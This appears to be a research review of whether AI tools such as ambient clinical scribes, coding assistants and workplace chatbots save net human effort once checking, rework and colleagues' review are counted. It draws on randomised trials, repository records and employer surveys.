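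Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* reports that, with an AI scribe, clinicians' combined score for exhaustion and disengagement from other people fell by 0.44 points on a five-point scale (margin of error 0.25 to 0.62). The share of clinicians with high work exhaustion was 56.1% without the scribe and 35.4% with it. Professional fulfilment rose only slightly. Rethinking Clinical Trials' *Grand Rounds January 30, 2026* (2026) reports that clinicians spent 21 fewer minutes a day on notes and 30 fewer on work outside normal hours.

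The second of these time savings depends on a few extreme observations. To make clinicians' days comparable, the researchers converted the log data to an eight-hour working day, which produced some implausible values. When Afshar and Baumann dropped the top 3% of observations, the saving outside working hours shrank from 30 minutes a day to about 11, with a margin of error that includes zero. Nearly 20 of the 30 minutes may therefore not be real. The saving in time spent on notes hardly changed when they dropped the top 0.5%.

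### Why people feel better when they save little time

Clinicians in both trials reported less strain but saved only a modest amount of time. Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time* describes the same pattern in a comparison of more than 1,800 scribe users with 6,770 other clinicians. In it, Rebecca Mishuris, the organisation's chief health information officer, says the time saved is unlikely to fully explain the changes in burnout.

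One explanation is that scribes remove an unpleasant kind of work. A doctor who no longer types while a patient is talking can concentrate on the patient. Ten clinicians interviewed after the Wisconsin trial said they focused more on patients and felt less stress. If so, workload fell even where time did not, and a study that used only logs would have missed the main benefit.

Expectations may also have contributed. The Wisconsin trial admitted only clinicians who were willing to use the technology, and some of them waited up to 12 weeks for it. People waiting for a tool they want may rate their work more harshly, which would make the scribe look better than it is. The 99.7% survey completion rate rules out the common problem of satisfied users being more likely to respond, but it doesn't remove the effect of expectations.

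A third possibility is that people felt less strain because they checked less. AONL's *Study analyzes impact of Providence’s ambient AI* describes records from an American health system in which after-hours documentation did not fall when clinicians first got a scribe, but fell later. The researchers suspected that clinicians had at first spent time in the evening checking notes for errors, and spent less time on this as the scribe became routine. Clinicians may have learned to check efficiently during the day. But like the fall in radiologists' rejections of blood-clot alerts, the decline could also reflect justified trust or complacency, and a log of minutes does not show which explanation is correct.

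AI also changes the work of the human scribes some doctors already had. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, a review of emergency-department studies, cites a human scribe programme that cut doctors' documentation time by 36%. In Wisconsin, 12 of the 66 clinicians had used scribes before the trial. After the health system expanded its use of the AI, the number of its clinicians with virtual scribes fell from 250 to 35, saving $4.4 million. A measure of total human effort should count the reduction in scribes' hours, but doctors' NASA-TLX scores and note-writing logs leave it out. When AI replaces a human scribe, total effort can fall even if the doctor has more checking to do.

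### Did the trials measure errors left in the notes?

Whether less strain came with worse notes depends on the errors left in the notes after clinicians signed them. Lukac and colleagues asked physicians how often they saw clinically significant inaccuracies. On a five-point scale, the answers averaged 2.7 for DAX Copilot and 2.8 for Nabla, which corresponds to "occasionally". Physicians also reported one mild adverse event. They presumably corrected the errors they noticed, so their answers give some idea of how much rework the drafts needed. The answers don't include errors that physicians missed, and a physician who read the drafts carelessly would have reported fewer inaccuracies.

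The Wisconsin team scored 7,966 notes for quality, probably using a language model. Afshar and Baumann list a language model acting as judge among the trial's tools for rating notes, and they give the length of the rated material in tokens, the units of text that such models process. Accuracy, which covered faithful extraction of information and any fabrication, averaged 4.44 out of 5. Thoroughness, which covered major omissions, averaged 4.57. Gong and colleagues' statement that neither trial measured documentation accuracy is therefore too strong, but the scores do not give an error rate.

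An average of 4.44 could come from small flaws in many notes or serious ones in a few. The standard deviation of 0.93 means that some notes scored below 4, because it could not have been above 0.5 if every note had scored either 4 or 5. Afshar and Baumann do not give the share of notes with a clinically important error, or a comparable accuracy score for notes written without AI. They also do not specify whether the judge rated the scribe's drafts, where errors determine how much correction is needed, or the notes that clinicians had signed, where any errors are ones the checking missed.

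Professional coders reviewed another 6,110 notes in the same trial and compared the recorded diagnoses with those used for billing. AI-assisted notes scored 6.87 out of 10 for agreement, and the others scored 5.94. The higher agreement may save billing staff some correction, but a note can match its billing codes and still include a symptom the patient never mentioned.

Preparations for the trial showed that errors can also spread through a whole service at once. *A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations* (2025) reports that a change to a note template cut diagnosis coding accuracy from 79% to 35%. The team found the problem through audits, and accuracy recovered after staff redesigned the template and retrained users. Clinicians' time in notes does not include the hours spent on auditing, redesign and training. Afshar and Baumann warn that the company can update a scribe without notice,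 so this kind of checking has to continue as long as people use the tool.

A direct test would have independent reviewers compare both AI-assisted and ordinary signed notes with recordings of the visits, since doctors writing without AI also forget and mishear things. The result could go into the break-even calculation used for the ten-minute task. A doctor who saves 21 minutes a day and writes ten notes a day saves about two minutes per note. If the scribe leaves one extra error in every 20 notes, it stops saving effort once the average error causes more than about 40 minutes of later work. If it leaves one in every 200, the threshold is about seven hours per error. Neither trial measured how many extra errors remained in signed notes or how much later work they caused.

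## Trials and records from software and office work

Software development was one of the first kinds of office work to widely adopt AI drafting tools, and it leaves unusually detailed records. Developers usually submit their work as a *pull request*, a proposed change that colleagues can inspect before somebody merges it into the project's main code. The hosting system stores who wrote each pull request, who commented on it and when somebody merged it, so researchers can study both the person who saves time by using AI and the colleague who has to check the result.

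### A randomised trial with experienced developers

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran the best-known trial of these tools. In the trial, 16 experienced developers completed 246 tasks, some with AI and some without (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The open-source projects they worked on averaged 1.1 million lines of code, and the developers had contributed to them for an average of five years.

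Each developer listed tasks they wanted to do anyway, such as fixing a bug, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then decided at random whether the developer could use AI for each task, so developers could not choose tasks to suit the tool. The trial ran from February to June 2025. Most participants used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which newer models have since surpassed.

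Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI (margin of error 2% to 39% longer). The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

The raw slowdown was 34%. The tasks randomly assigned to AI had been forecast to take slightly longer, so the researchers used the forecasts to adjust for difficulty, which lowered the estimate to 19%. Other methods of analysis also found a slowdown. The developers reported their own hours, including time spent on changes that reviewers requested, but the trial did not count the reviewers' hours, so it measures only the developers' share of total human effort.

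### Where the developers' time went

Becker and colleagues labelled 143 hours of screen recordings in steps of about ten seconds and analysed the 84 hours that passed their quality checks. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up. About 9% of their time went to reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output, and 4% to waiting for it. They also spent time writing prompts and were idle for somewhat longer.

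In a 119-minute task, those shares come to about 11 minutes of review and clean-up and five minutes of waiting. Removing all 16 minutes would still leave the task slightly longer than the 100 minutes it takes without AI, so checking does not explain the whole slowdown. However, testing and debugging were labeled separately, so the 9% probably leaves out some of the work of checking whether the AI's code was right.

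Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. They often read, tested or modified a suggestion before rejecting it, and one developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before discarding everything and starting over by hand. Three-quarters of the developers said they read every line of AI-generated code, all said they had to modify it, and 56% said they often had to make major changes.

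The earlier example of the ten-minute task shows why so many rejections are a problem. If setting up a request takes one minute, checking takes four, and 56% of outputs have to be redone by hand, the average is 1 + 4 + 0.56 × 10 = 10.6 minutes, compared with ten minutes for doing the whole task by hand. In this example, the aid saves time only if people can use more than half of its outputs. The example is only an illustration, because a suggestion in the trial was usually only part of a task, and developers sometimes tried a new prompt before giving up.

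The slowdown was larger on tasks the developers had more experience with. Some developers found AI very useful on unfamiliar work. One, who was using Git hooks for the first time, thought the task would have taken three more hours without AI. The evidence on experience comes from small subsets of the tasks, and Becker and colleagues call it speculative.

Earlier experiments found that developers worked 21% and 56% faster with AI, but researchers had made up the tasks. In the experiment with the 56% gain, published in 2023, developers wrote a very simple web server that had to pass several automated tests. The code did not need to fit into a large existing project, and the tests did much of the checking.

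### Why the developers thought they were faster

The developers were free to ignore the AI, so having it available should not have slowed them down if they knew its effect. They predicted reasonably well which tasks would take longest, with a correlation between forecast and actual time of 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without it. But even after months of use, they were wrong about whether the AI sped them up or slowed them down.

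One reason may be that developers don't do the same task both with and without AI, so they can't compare the two. Some developers also said that working with AI took less effort, and they may have mistaken ease for speed. AI scribes likewise reduced doctors' reported strain by more than the change in their hours would suggest. A slower method that feels easier could still be worth using, but an employer who relied on these developers' estimates of the time saved would have been about 40 percentage points too optimistic.

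Outside experts' forecasts were no more accurate. After reading a detailed description of the trial, economists predicted a 39% reduction in time and machine-learning experts predicted 38%.

### The second trial and its missing tasks

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. Its February 2026 update (METR, 2026) covers 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took 18% less time for the ten developers who had taken part in the first trial (margin of error from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less time for the 47 new developers (from 15% less to 9% more). Both margins include no change in time.

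METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks they probably understate the benefit. By late 2025, many developers did not want to do half of their work without AI, so some refused to join. The lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably kept others away. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had withheld some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it.

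A trial can miss a large saving if developers withhold a few tasks from it. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that each take ten hours with or without AI, and a tenth that takes 20 hours by hand and two with AI. AI cuts the total from 110 hours to 92, a saving of 16%, but the trial will show no saving if the developer withholds the tenth task.

Some developers also failed to finish tasks they were assigned to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If they gave up on the longest ones, unaided work would look faster than it was. Developers who ran AI agents (systems that carry out a task over many steps on their own) often worked on something else while they waited. They found it hard to say how much time they had spent on each task, and an hour that covered two tasks could easily be counted in full for both.

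How much these problems matter depends partly on whether developers can tell which tasks AI will speed up. Their forecasts in the first trial give reason to doubt that they can. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an independent reanalysis, found a 12% speed-up on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour, compared with 5% on the others. The forecasts were therefore somewhat informative, but TFD chose the one-hour cut-off partly because it gave a larger difference, and did not calculate the uncertainty.

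TFD then assumed that half of the developers and tasks were missing and that these resembled the most favourable cases in the data. This raised the estimated overall speed-up from 6% to about 20%. The true figure could be higher still, because the withheld tasks may have been unlike any that developers submitted. The second trial suggests that AI had probably begun to save experienced developers time by early 2026, as METR believes, but nobody knows how much.

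### Estimates that do not need an unaided group

If developers refuse to work without AI, researchers have to estimate how long the work would have taken without it. METR (2026) tried this with 5,305 transcripts of seven staff members using Claude Code, a coding agent, in January 2026. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each task without AI. The estimates implied that the staff completed these tasks 1.5 to 13 times as fast with Claude Code.

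METR calls these figures a soft upper bound and believes the true productivity gain is substantially lower. People who have AI take on tasks they would otherwise have skipped. Suppose a researcher spends an hour with AI building a chart that would have taken ten hours by hand. The transcript method counts nine hours saved, but if the researcher would never have built the chart by hand, they have spent an extra hour. Epoch AI, a research institute, gives the same warning about its estimate of the effort behind the output of Codex engineers, who would have built less or built differently without AI.

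Beliefs about how much AI speeds up work have meanwhile become more optimistic. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Respondents gave lower estimates of how much more valuable their work had become, with medians between 1.4 and 2 times. METR's employees gave the lowest estimates of added value, perhaps because they knew the results of the 2025 trial. AI tools improved over that year, so the higher estimates may be right, but the trial showed that such estimates cannot replace measurement.

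### When developers produce more than reviewers can read

METR's trials left out reviewers' work, which is central to *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026). The study covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a mid-sized software firm from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the firm's chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year.

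Pull requests per active developer rose 109%, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. AI may not have caused all of this increase. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, allowing for changes that affected everyone in the same month. Their main estimate is that AI use raised output by 46%. Two stricter methods put the average increase at 14% to 18%, and one of those results was not statistically significant. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate a gain that grows with use.

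Starting to use AI raised developers' output by about 44% in projects created since 2022, compared with 12% in older ones, where the increase could be due to chance. This fits METR's finding that AI slowed people down in large, mature projects.

The total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level because the number of developers also rose. The number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so the load per reviewer doubled. The company coped mostly by having people review less. The table shows how the shares changed and what they imply for every 100 pull requests before the rise and the corresponding 310 after it.

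| Review of pull requests | Share before | Share after | Per 100 before | Per 310 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% | 89 | 211 |
| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% | 39 | 65 |
| No human review | 11% | 32% | 11 | 99 |

Pull requests that no colleague had reviewed therefore became about nine times as common. People commented on more pull requests than before, but this was because there were more reviewers. The median reviewer commented on about three a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. The share of pull requests covered by AI reviewing software rose from about 19% to 84%.

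After the June 2025 announcement, among pull requests that humans reviewed, those the company labelled as AI-authored took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging or closing than others of the same size by the same developer in the same month. They received 9% more human comments but did not go through more rounds of revision. The 20% is a difference in turnaround time, so reviewers did not necessarily spend that much longer reading. The AI-authored changes may also have been more complicated than others of the same size.

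Company-wide turnaround later improved because more pull requests received no written human comment. Among those that did receive one, the slowest tenth took at least 73 hours in 2026, up from about 63 before the surge.

### Did less review let more errors through?

He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, stayed flat or fell slightly. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-authored pull request with a bug fix than with a new feature. The merge rate was roughly stable, slipping from 91% to 85%. Combined with the large growth in total pull requests, that decline implies about five times as many unmerged ones, and people had spent time on at least some of those.

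These measures can miss a lot. A revert happens only if somebody notices a serious problem soon enough to undo the change. Bug fixes per developer rose 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests in the same analysis, but the records do not show whether the fixes dealt with old faults or new ones from AI. He and colleagues had no data on service failures or on how easy the code would be to change later. They cite an experiment by Borg and colleagues (2026) in which developers found code written with AI no harder to build on, which counts against the concern that such code creates a lot of hidden extra work later.

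The company's records allow a crude estimate of net effort. Developers were active on 14.1 days a month before the change and 15.2 after it, and the average time between their first and last recorded actions of the day grew from 4.7 to 5.6 hours. Multiplying these gives about 66 hours a month before and 85 after. Per pull request, hours fell by nearly 40%, from 3.1 to 1.9. The estimate includes reviewing, which the developers also did, but leaves out meetings and design work. Colleagues usually reviewed pull requests before the change and did so less often after it, so the estimate doesn't compare effort at the same stated quality. The saving would have been smaller if the company had kept its old standard of review.

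He and colleagues describe the firm as an unusually favourable case, with unlimited AI budgets and many new projects. They also cite Xu and colleagues (2025), who found that elsewhere the added output left maintenance to a shrinking group of experienced reviewers, whose own productivity fell. A company that measured only its junior staff's output would record a gain without measuring that decline.

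### Fast merging can mean little checking

*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that in public open-source projects, pull requests from all five coding agents it examined merged faster on average than those written by people, although those from four of the five drew more comments. People may give agents simpler tasks, which would shorten the time to merge without saving any effort on comparable work.

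Pull requests may also merge quickly because nobody reviewed them. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written by a human and AI together were closed without any explicit review. Contributors who had little responsibility for the code got these changes approved faster and with less scrutiny than the project's core members. The reverse was true for changes written by people alone. A short time to merge can therefore reflect good code, an easy task or a skipped check.

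*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. Colleagues reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI, and the rate for those with such traces was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, so not all of it comes from the use of AI. This suggests that a small number of very active people, who get little review, produce many of the AI-assisted changes.

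Software that reviews code might reduce human reviewers' work, but the evidence so far concerns speed. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) examined GitHub's Copilot reviewer. Human-written pull requests that it reviewed had a 4.2% higher chance of merging at any given moment than pull requests it had not reviewed. For bot-written ones the chance was 21.5% lower, possibly because the changes were worse. Neither figure measures how much human reading time the software saved, or how much time it added by raising points that someone had to answer.

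### More code but few extra releases

A pull request is still only an intermediate product. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest code-hosting site, through to the software they released. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier. The tools ranged from autocomplete, which suggests code as a person types, to agents that work alone until they finish a task. For developers who adopted all of them, the estimated cumulative effects were:

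| Output | Level after adoption, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

If these developers worked the same hours as before, effort per commit fell by 64% and effort per release by 23%. The study did not measure hours, so these figures are useful only for comparing the two outputs. A company's estimate of the saving can therefore vary almost threefold depending on which output it counts.

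Demirer and colleagues attribute the pattern to human bottlenecks. People have to decide what to build, review the changes and prepare the release, and AI had not sped up these steps as much as it had sped up writing code. In their model, the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort, which measures how easily one can replace the other, is 0.25. A value well below 1 means that more of one helps little without more of the other.

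A simplified version with a single stage shows how strong the limit is. If code and human effort have equal weight and both start at 1, an elasticity of 0.25 gives

*output = [½ × code⁻³ + ½ × (human effort)⁻³]^(−1/3)*

Doubling the amount of code raises output by 21%, and even an unlimited amount raises it by only 26% unless human effort also increases. The full model, which has several stages with weights estimated from data, also limits how much output can grow without more human effort. This supports Catalini and colleagues' argument that checking limits output once production becomes easy, though the model groups checking with other human work, such as planning.

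Another possible explanation is that developers put more into each release, in which case counting releases understates the gain. Developers also chose when to adopt the tools, and may have done so as they were starting a busy project. Demirer and colleagues tried to rule this out by matching developers on their recent activity and by testing the method on coding tools without AI. The data on app use are evidence against the idea that developers put more into each release. New apps became more common in most of the four app marketplaces studied, but the total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase in any of them. Either many of the new apps were poor, or people were slow to discover them.

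Estimates based on the amount of code need particular care, because lines of code in the GitHub data grew far faster than anything that users would notice. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used this figure to calculate that AI coding agents had more than doubled the output of the company's researchers. The calculation assumes that each line is as good and as concise as before, and Kwa presents the result as a personal opinion with which others at METR disagree.

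Better agents could ease the bottleneck by needing less supervision. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI reported in September 2026 that more than half of its agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks still needed human intervention. The human effort depends on how long the interventions took and how closely somebody had to watch to know when to step in. Most of the time saved would remain after a ten-minute correction but not after hours of monitoring. The figure covers only successful tasks, and a full count would include the time people spent on failed ones.

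### Customer support, where a reply is quick to judge

AI has produced a clearer gain in customer support. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 support workers at a firm that introduced an AI assistant in stages. The assistant, which predates ChatGPT, suggested replies during live chats, and workers could send, edit or ignore them. Access to it raised the number of issues resolved per hour by 15% on average.

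This measure captures more of the net effort than a count of pull requests does, because it includes the time workers spend reading and correcting suggestions. The suggestions are also easy to check because a reply is a few sentences long, the customer's question is on the same screen, and the customer usually reveals within minutes whether the answer worked. The study did not vary how hard the replies were to check, so it cannot show how much of the gain came from easy checking. Support workers also handle many similar questions, which makes good suggestions easier to produce.

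Customers asked to speak to a manager less often, so less work seems to have been passed up to senior staff. The gains went mainly to less experienced workers, who became faster and better. The most experienced workers became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly. They already knew good answers, so a suggestion could save them little beyond typing, and following a mediocre one could make their reply worse.

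## Surveys of time saved and time spent checking

Most office work leaves less detailed records than software projects do, so employers who want to know whether AI saves effort usually ask their staff. Surveys reach thousands of people in ordinary jobs and can cover time spent checking AI outputs, which payroll records don't show. But companies that sell workplace software paid for many of these surveys, and respondents have to estimate hours that nobody measured.

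### Eleven hours saved and 6.4 hours spent

*The Work AI Index 2026* (Hinds, Hoffman and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 6,000 full-time workers who do most of their work on a computer, from December 2025 to January 2026. Half were in the United States, a quarter in the United Kingdom and a quarter in Australia. Several of the researchers are university academics, but they published through the Work AI Institute, which Glean sponsors. Glean sells software that gives AI tools access to a company's information, and the Index names missing context as a main cause of wasted time.

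Workers said AI automation saved them roughly 11 hours a week, but they also spent 6.4 hours a week making AI usable, which the Index calls "botsitting". Glean compares the two figures in *The hidden work of making AI usable* and concludes that botsitting takes up more than half of the time saved.

Of the 6.4 hours, workers spent 2.3 giving the AI information it lacked, 2.2 supervising its output, 1.7 debugging, and 0.2 on clean-up and switching between tools. Only the supervision is mainly verification, as the debugging is mostly rework. The Los Angeles Times' *AI is cutting hours of office work* introduces the whole total as checking, fixing and rerunning, which leaves out the time spent giving the AI information, the largest item.

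The 6.4 hours were 37% of the time people spent with AI. They spent another 36% producing work with it and 27% learning the tools and building agents. These shares imply about 17 hours a week with AI, including 6.2 hours producing work and 4.7 hours learning and building.

### How the same answers can mean a gain of 11 hours or 5

The net saving is 4.6 hours (11 minus 6.4) only if people had not already deducted the 6.4 hours when they estimated their savings. Suppose Ana and Ben each have work that takes 20 hours a week without AI. Both say that AI saves them 11 hours and that they spend 6.4 hours making its output usable.

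| Hours per week | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Work by hand, without AI | 20 | 20 |
| Work still done by hand, with AI | 2.6 | 9 |
| Making AI output usable | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Total with AI | 9 | 15.4 |
| Net saving | 11 | 4.6 |

Ana compared her whole week with and without AI, so the 11 hours she reports saving already account for checking. Ben counted only the 11 hours of drafting he no longer does. Subtracting the 6.4 hours of checking is right for Ben but understates Ana's saving by more than half. If Ben also left out 4.7 hours of learning and building, he saves nothing, although some of that time may benefit him later.

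Two other figures suggest that the Index's 11 hours are closer to Ben's answer. Workers said that AI automated 27% of their output, and 27% of a 40-hour week is 10.8 hours. The 11 hours may therefore simply be that share converted into hours, with nothing deducted for supervision. In a survey that the software company Workday commissioned in November 2025, 85% of employees said they saved between one and seven hours a week. For the average in that survey to reach 11 hours, the other 15% would have to save more than 33 hours each. The two samples differ, but probably not by enough to explain the gap.

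Paul Leonardi, one of the Index's researchers, told the Los Angeles Times that most people don't realise how much time they spend working on the tools to get their savings. If he is right, many respondents could not have deducted that time accurately even if they had tried.

In some surveys, whether AI saves any time depends on whether the reported savings already subtract the time spent checking. Accounting Today's *Time saved by AI partially canceled out by time spent checking AI* reports a survey by Foxit, a document software company, in which ordinary users saved 3.6 hours a week and spent three hours and 50 minutes reviewing AI output. They lost 14 minutes a week if the 3.6 hours was measured before subtracting review time, and gained 3.6 hours if it was measured after.

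If the question were clearer, respondents would still have to guess how long the same work would have taken without AI, and even the experienced developers in METR's study misjudged their own speed. Some work has no unaided time to compare with, since 63% of workers in the Index said AI let them do things they couldn't do before.

### Repairing AI work from colleagues

Workday's *Beyond Productivity*, published in January 2026, is the source of the claim that rework uses up nearly 40% of the time AI saves. Workday sells software for managing staff and finances. Hanover Research surveyed 3,200 people for the report, half of them directors or above, at organisations with at least $100 million in annual revenue. Everyone surveyed used AI or had personal exposure to it at work.

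Respondents estimated the time they saved each week and the time they spent clarifying, correcting or rewriting poor AI outputs "received from others". Workday took the midpoint of each range people chose, added up the hours, and divided the time spent fixing outputs by the time saved, which gave 37%. By Workday's definition, the time spent fixing outputs goes to work passed on by colleagues, which most studies of AI leave out. Semafor's *Time well spent?* (2026) treated it as time people spend checking and correcting their own AI tools' outputs.

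This figure is easier to subtract than the Index's 6.4 hours, because a person who saved an hour on a draft has probably not deducted the time a colleague later spent repairing it. The 37% excludes the time people spend checking their own AI output, so the total loss could be larger. It could also be smaller, because colleagues sent each other poor drafts before AI.

Workday also claims that only 14% of employees consistently come out ahead. This is hard to reconcile with the 37% figure, which implies that respondents as a group kept nearly two-thirds of the time they saved. The 14% appears to come from sorting people into high and low groups for time saved and time spent fixing. Someone who saves six hours and spends two fixing output could fall into the high-fixing group and still save four hours overall.

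In September 2025, BetterUp, a coaching company, and the Stanford Social Media Lab asked 1,150 full-time US employees about what they called "workslop", AI-made content that looks like good work but doesn't move a task forward. According to Accounting Today, 40% said they had received some in the previous month. It most often passed between peers (40%), but 18% went from staff to their managers and 16% from managers to their teams. Recipients had to judge both that the work was poor and that AI had made it, so the figures may include some bad human writing.

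Each incident took nearly two hours to deal with, according to Jeffrey, in *Companies are losing money to AI "workslop" that slows everything down*. Averaged across all employees, that would be about 11 minutes a week if each recipient had one incident a month, and nearly an hour a week if each had five. The effect on total effort therefore depends heavily on the number of incidents per recipient, as well as the number of recipients.

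The time per incident is also uncertain. In the Index, people who corrected or redid AI-assisted work spent an average of 19 to 23 minutes each time, about a fifth of the BetterUp and Stanford figure. The Index's question covered any such correction, while the BetterUp and Stanford question was about work that wasted the recipient's time, which probably brought worse cases to mind.

### Who is missing from the averages

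A survey of AI users leaves out people who tried AI and gave up, and people who never used it but have to deal with its output. For example, *AI at Work* (2026), by the consulting firm BCG, found that 42% of frontline office employees who regularly used AI saved at least a working day each week.

Suppose 60 of a company's 100 employees use AI regularly and save four hours a week each. The other 40 save nothing and spend half an hour a week each sorting out colleagues' AI output. A survey of regular users would find an average saving of four hours a week, but the average net saving across all 100 employees is 2.2 hours.

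When asked how much time AI saves, regular users too may think of the tasks that went well and forget the time they lost on failed attempts. Workers in the Index said that 36% of their AI sessions failed and needed a restart or substantial rework.

### Danish surveys linked to pay and hours

Surveys from Denmark avoid several of these problems. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, worked with the national statistics office to survey people in 11 occupations highly exposed to AI chatbots, including accountants, office clerks, teachers and software developers. In late 2024, they invited 115,000 people, whether or not they used AI, and received about 25,000 complete responses from 7,000 workplaces. They linked the answers to administrative records of each person's pay and hours. To test whether people keen to respond differed from others, they randomly varied the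 incentives for taking part, and the findings held up.

An earlier version of the study, Humlum and Vestergaard's *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), found average time savings of 3%. TechRadar's *Generative AI isn't biting into wages, replacing workers, and isn't saving time* reports the figure for users as 2.8%, or just over an hour in a 40-hour week. That is about a tenth of the saving in the Work AI Index. AI tools improved during the year between the surveys, and the Index's sample leans towards senior staff, technology firms and places where AI use is common. Differences in the survey questions may explain much of the remaining gap. The Danish figure is still the workers' own estimate, so it too could be the saving before or after subtracting time spent checking.

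Humlum and Vestergaard compared changes in pay and hours for chatbot users and similar non-users after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Two years later, the average difference was close to zero, and the margins of error ruled out effects larger than 2%. The result was the same for daily users and for people who reported large productivity gains.

The time savings could still be real despite these results. Among users, 85% said they had put saved time into other job tasks, and fewer than 10% said they had taken more breaks or leisure. People who do other tasks in the saved time produce more or better work in the same hours. Pay is an even weaker test of whether time was saved. According to TechRadar, only 3% to 7% of the savings turned into higher earnings. If 7% of a 2.8% gain reached workers' pay, earnings would rise by about 0.2%, far too little for the study to detect.

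The hours data make it unlikely that users took the 2.8% saving entirely as shorter working hours, because the study would probably have detected a drop of that size. However, recorded hours can miss unpaid evening work, and the comparison cannot detect a change that affected users and non-users equally.

The Danish surveys also show that AI creates work for some users. Where employers did not encourage or provide chatbots or train people to use them, 8% of users had taken on entirely new tasks because of AI. The share was about 17% where employers did at least one of these things. About 35% of the new AI-related tasks involved reviewing the quality of AI output or dealing with ethics and compliance. Others involved generating content or fitting AI into existing work.

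Some of this work falls on people who don't use AI. About 4% of non-users reported new work because of chatbots, as did 10% of teachers who had never used one. Much of the teachers' extra work was monitoring and responding to students' use of AI, such as detecting homework written by a chatbot. A survey of AI users would miss the time these teachers lost, even though it would count any time their students saved. The Danish surveys recorded whether people had new tasks but not how many hours those tasks took, so the new work can't be subtracted from the 2.8%.

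Employers report a similar pattern. Humlum and Vestergaard cite a 2026 study by Yotzov and colleagues, who found that many firms had adopted generative AI but saw limited effects on employment or revenue per worker.

### Who checks, and who passes work on unchecked

Surveys are more convincing about how common checking is than about how long it takes, because people can remember whether they fixed something last month much more easily than they can add up the minutes they spent. In the Index, 77% of workers had corrected or redone AI-assisted work in the past month, and 30% did so at least weekly.

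Estimates of checking time vary widely. Supervising output took 2.2 hours a week in the Index, but Accounting Today reports a survey by Sage, an accounting software company, in which 48% of finance professionals spent at least 15 hours a week on verification. Finance staff checked figures long before AI, so the Sage figure may include checking that AI didn't create.

In the Index, 39% of people who used AI for at least half their working time cleaned up AI-assisted work every week, compared with 20% of those who used it for less than a fifth. But the heavier users spent at least two and a half times as much of their working time with AI, so they may well have done less clean-up per hour of use. Workday found that people aged 25 to 34 made up 46% of the employees with the heaviest rework. This would mean that the age group carried a greater burden only if it made up less than 46% of the whole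 sample.

Workers who said AI had improved both their productivity and the quality of their work spent 40% of their time with AI making its output usable, while those who saw less benefit spent 33%. The first group was also more likely to have caught and fixed an AI error in the past month (79% against 64%). Careful checking may help people get more from AI, or people who benefit from AI may use it more and so meet more errors. Either way, the time these workers spent checking was not all wasted.

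Many people also admit to skipping checks. In the Index, 39% said they sometimes delivered AI-assisted work they had not fully checked, and 41% sometimes delivered work they couldn't explain if asked. About 12% said they had passed on output they believed was wrong. The share who delivered work they hadn't fully checked was lower than average in health care (32%) and professional services (28%). Hinds and colleagues' headline figure of 69% for careless use includes people who used unapproved tools or blamed AI for their own mistakes, so it does not measure unchecked work.

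The true share of people who sometimes skip checks may be higher than 39%, since few employees like to admit it. But "sometimes" could mean one output in five or one in a thousand. Measuring how often people skip checks requires records of the work itself, such as a software firm's code-review logs.

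## Estimating the net effect before deployment

Employers can measure the net effect themselves rather than rely on their staff's recollections, and can do most of this before anyone relies on the aid. The procedure has nine steps. The employer defines the unit of work and the quality it requires, times the task without the aid, runs the aid on local cases without acting on its outputs, times people checking those outputs, and plants errors to see how many the checkers catch. It then combines these measurements into an estimate, varies the uncertain ones to see how the estimate changes, runs a randomised pilot, and decides in advance what result would end the pilot. The early steps are cheap, so an employer can drop an unpromising aid before the expensive ones begin.

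### Timing the task without the aid

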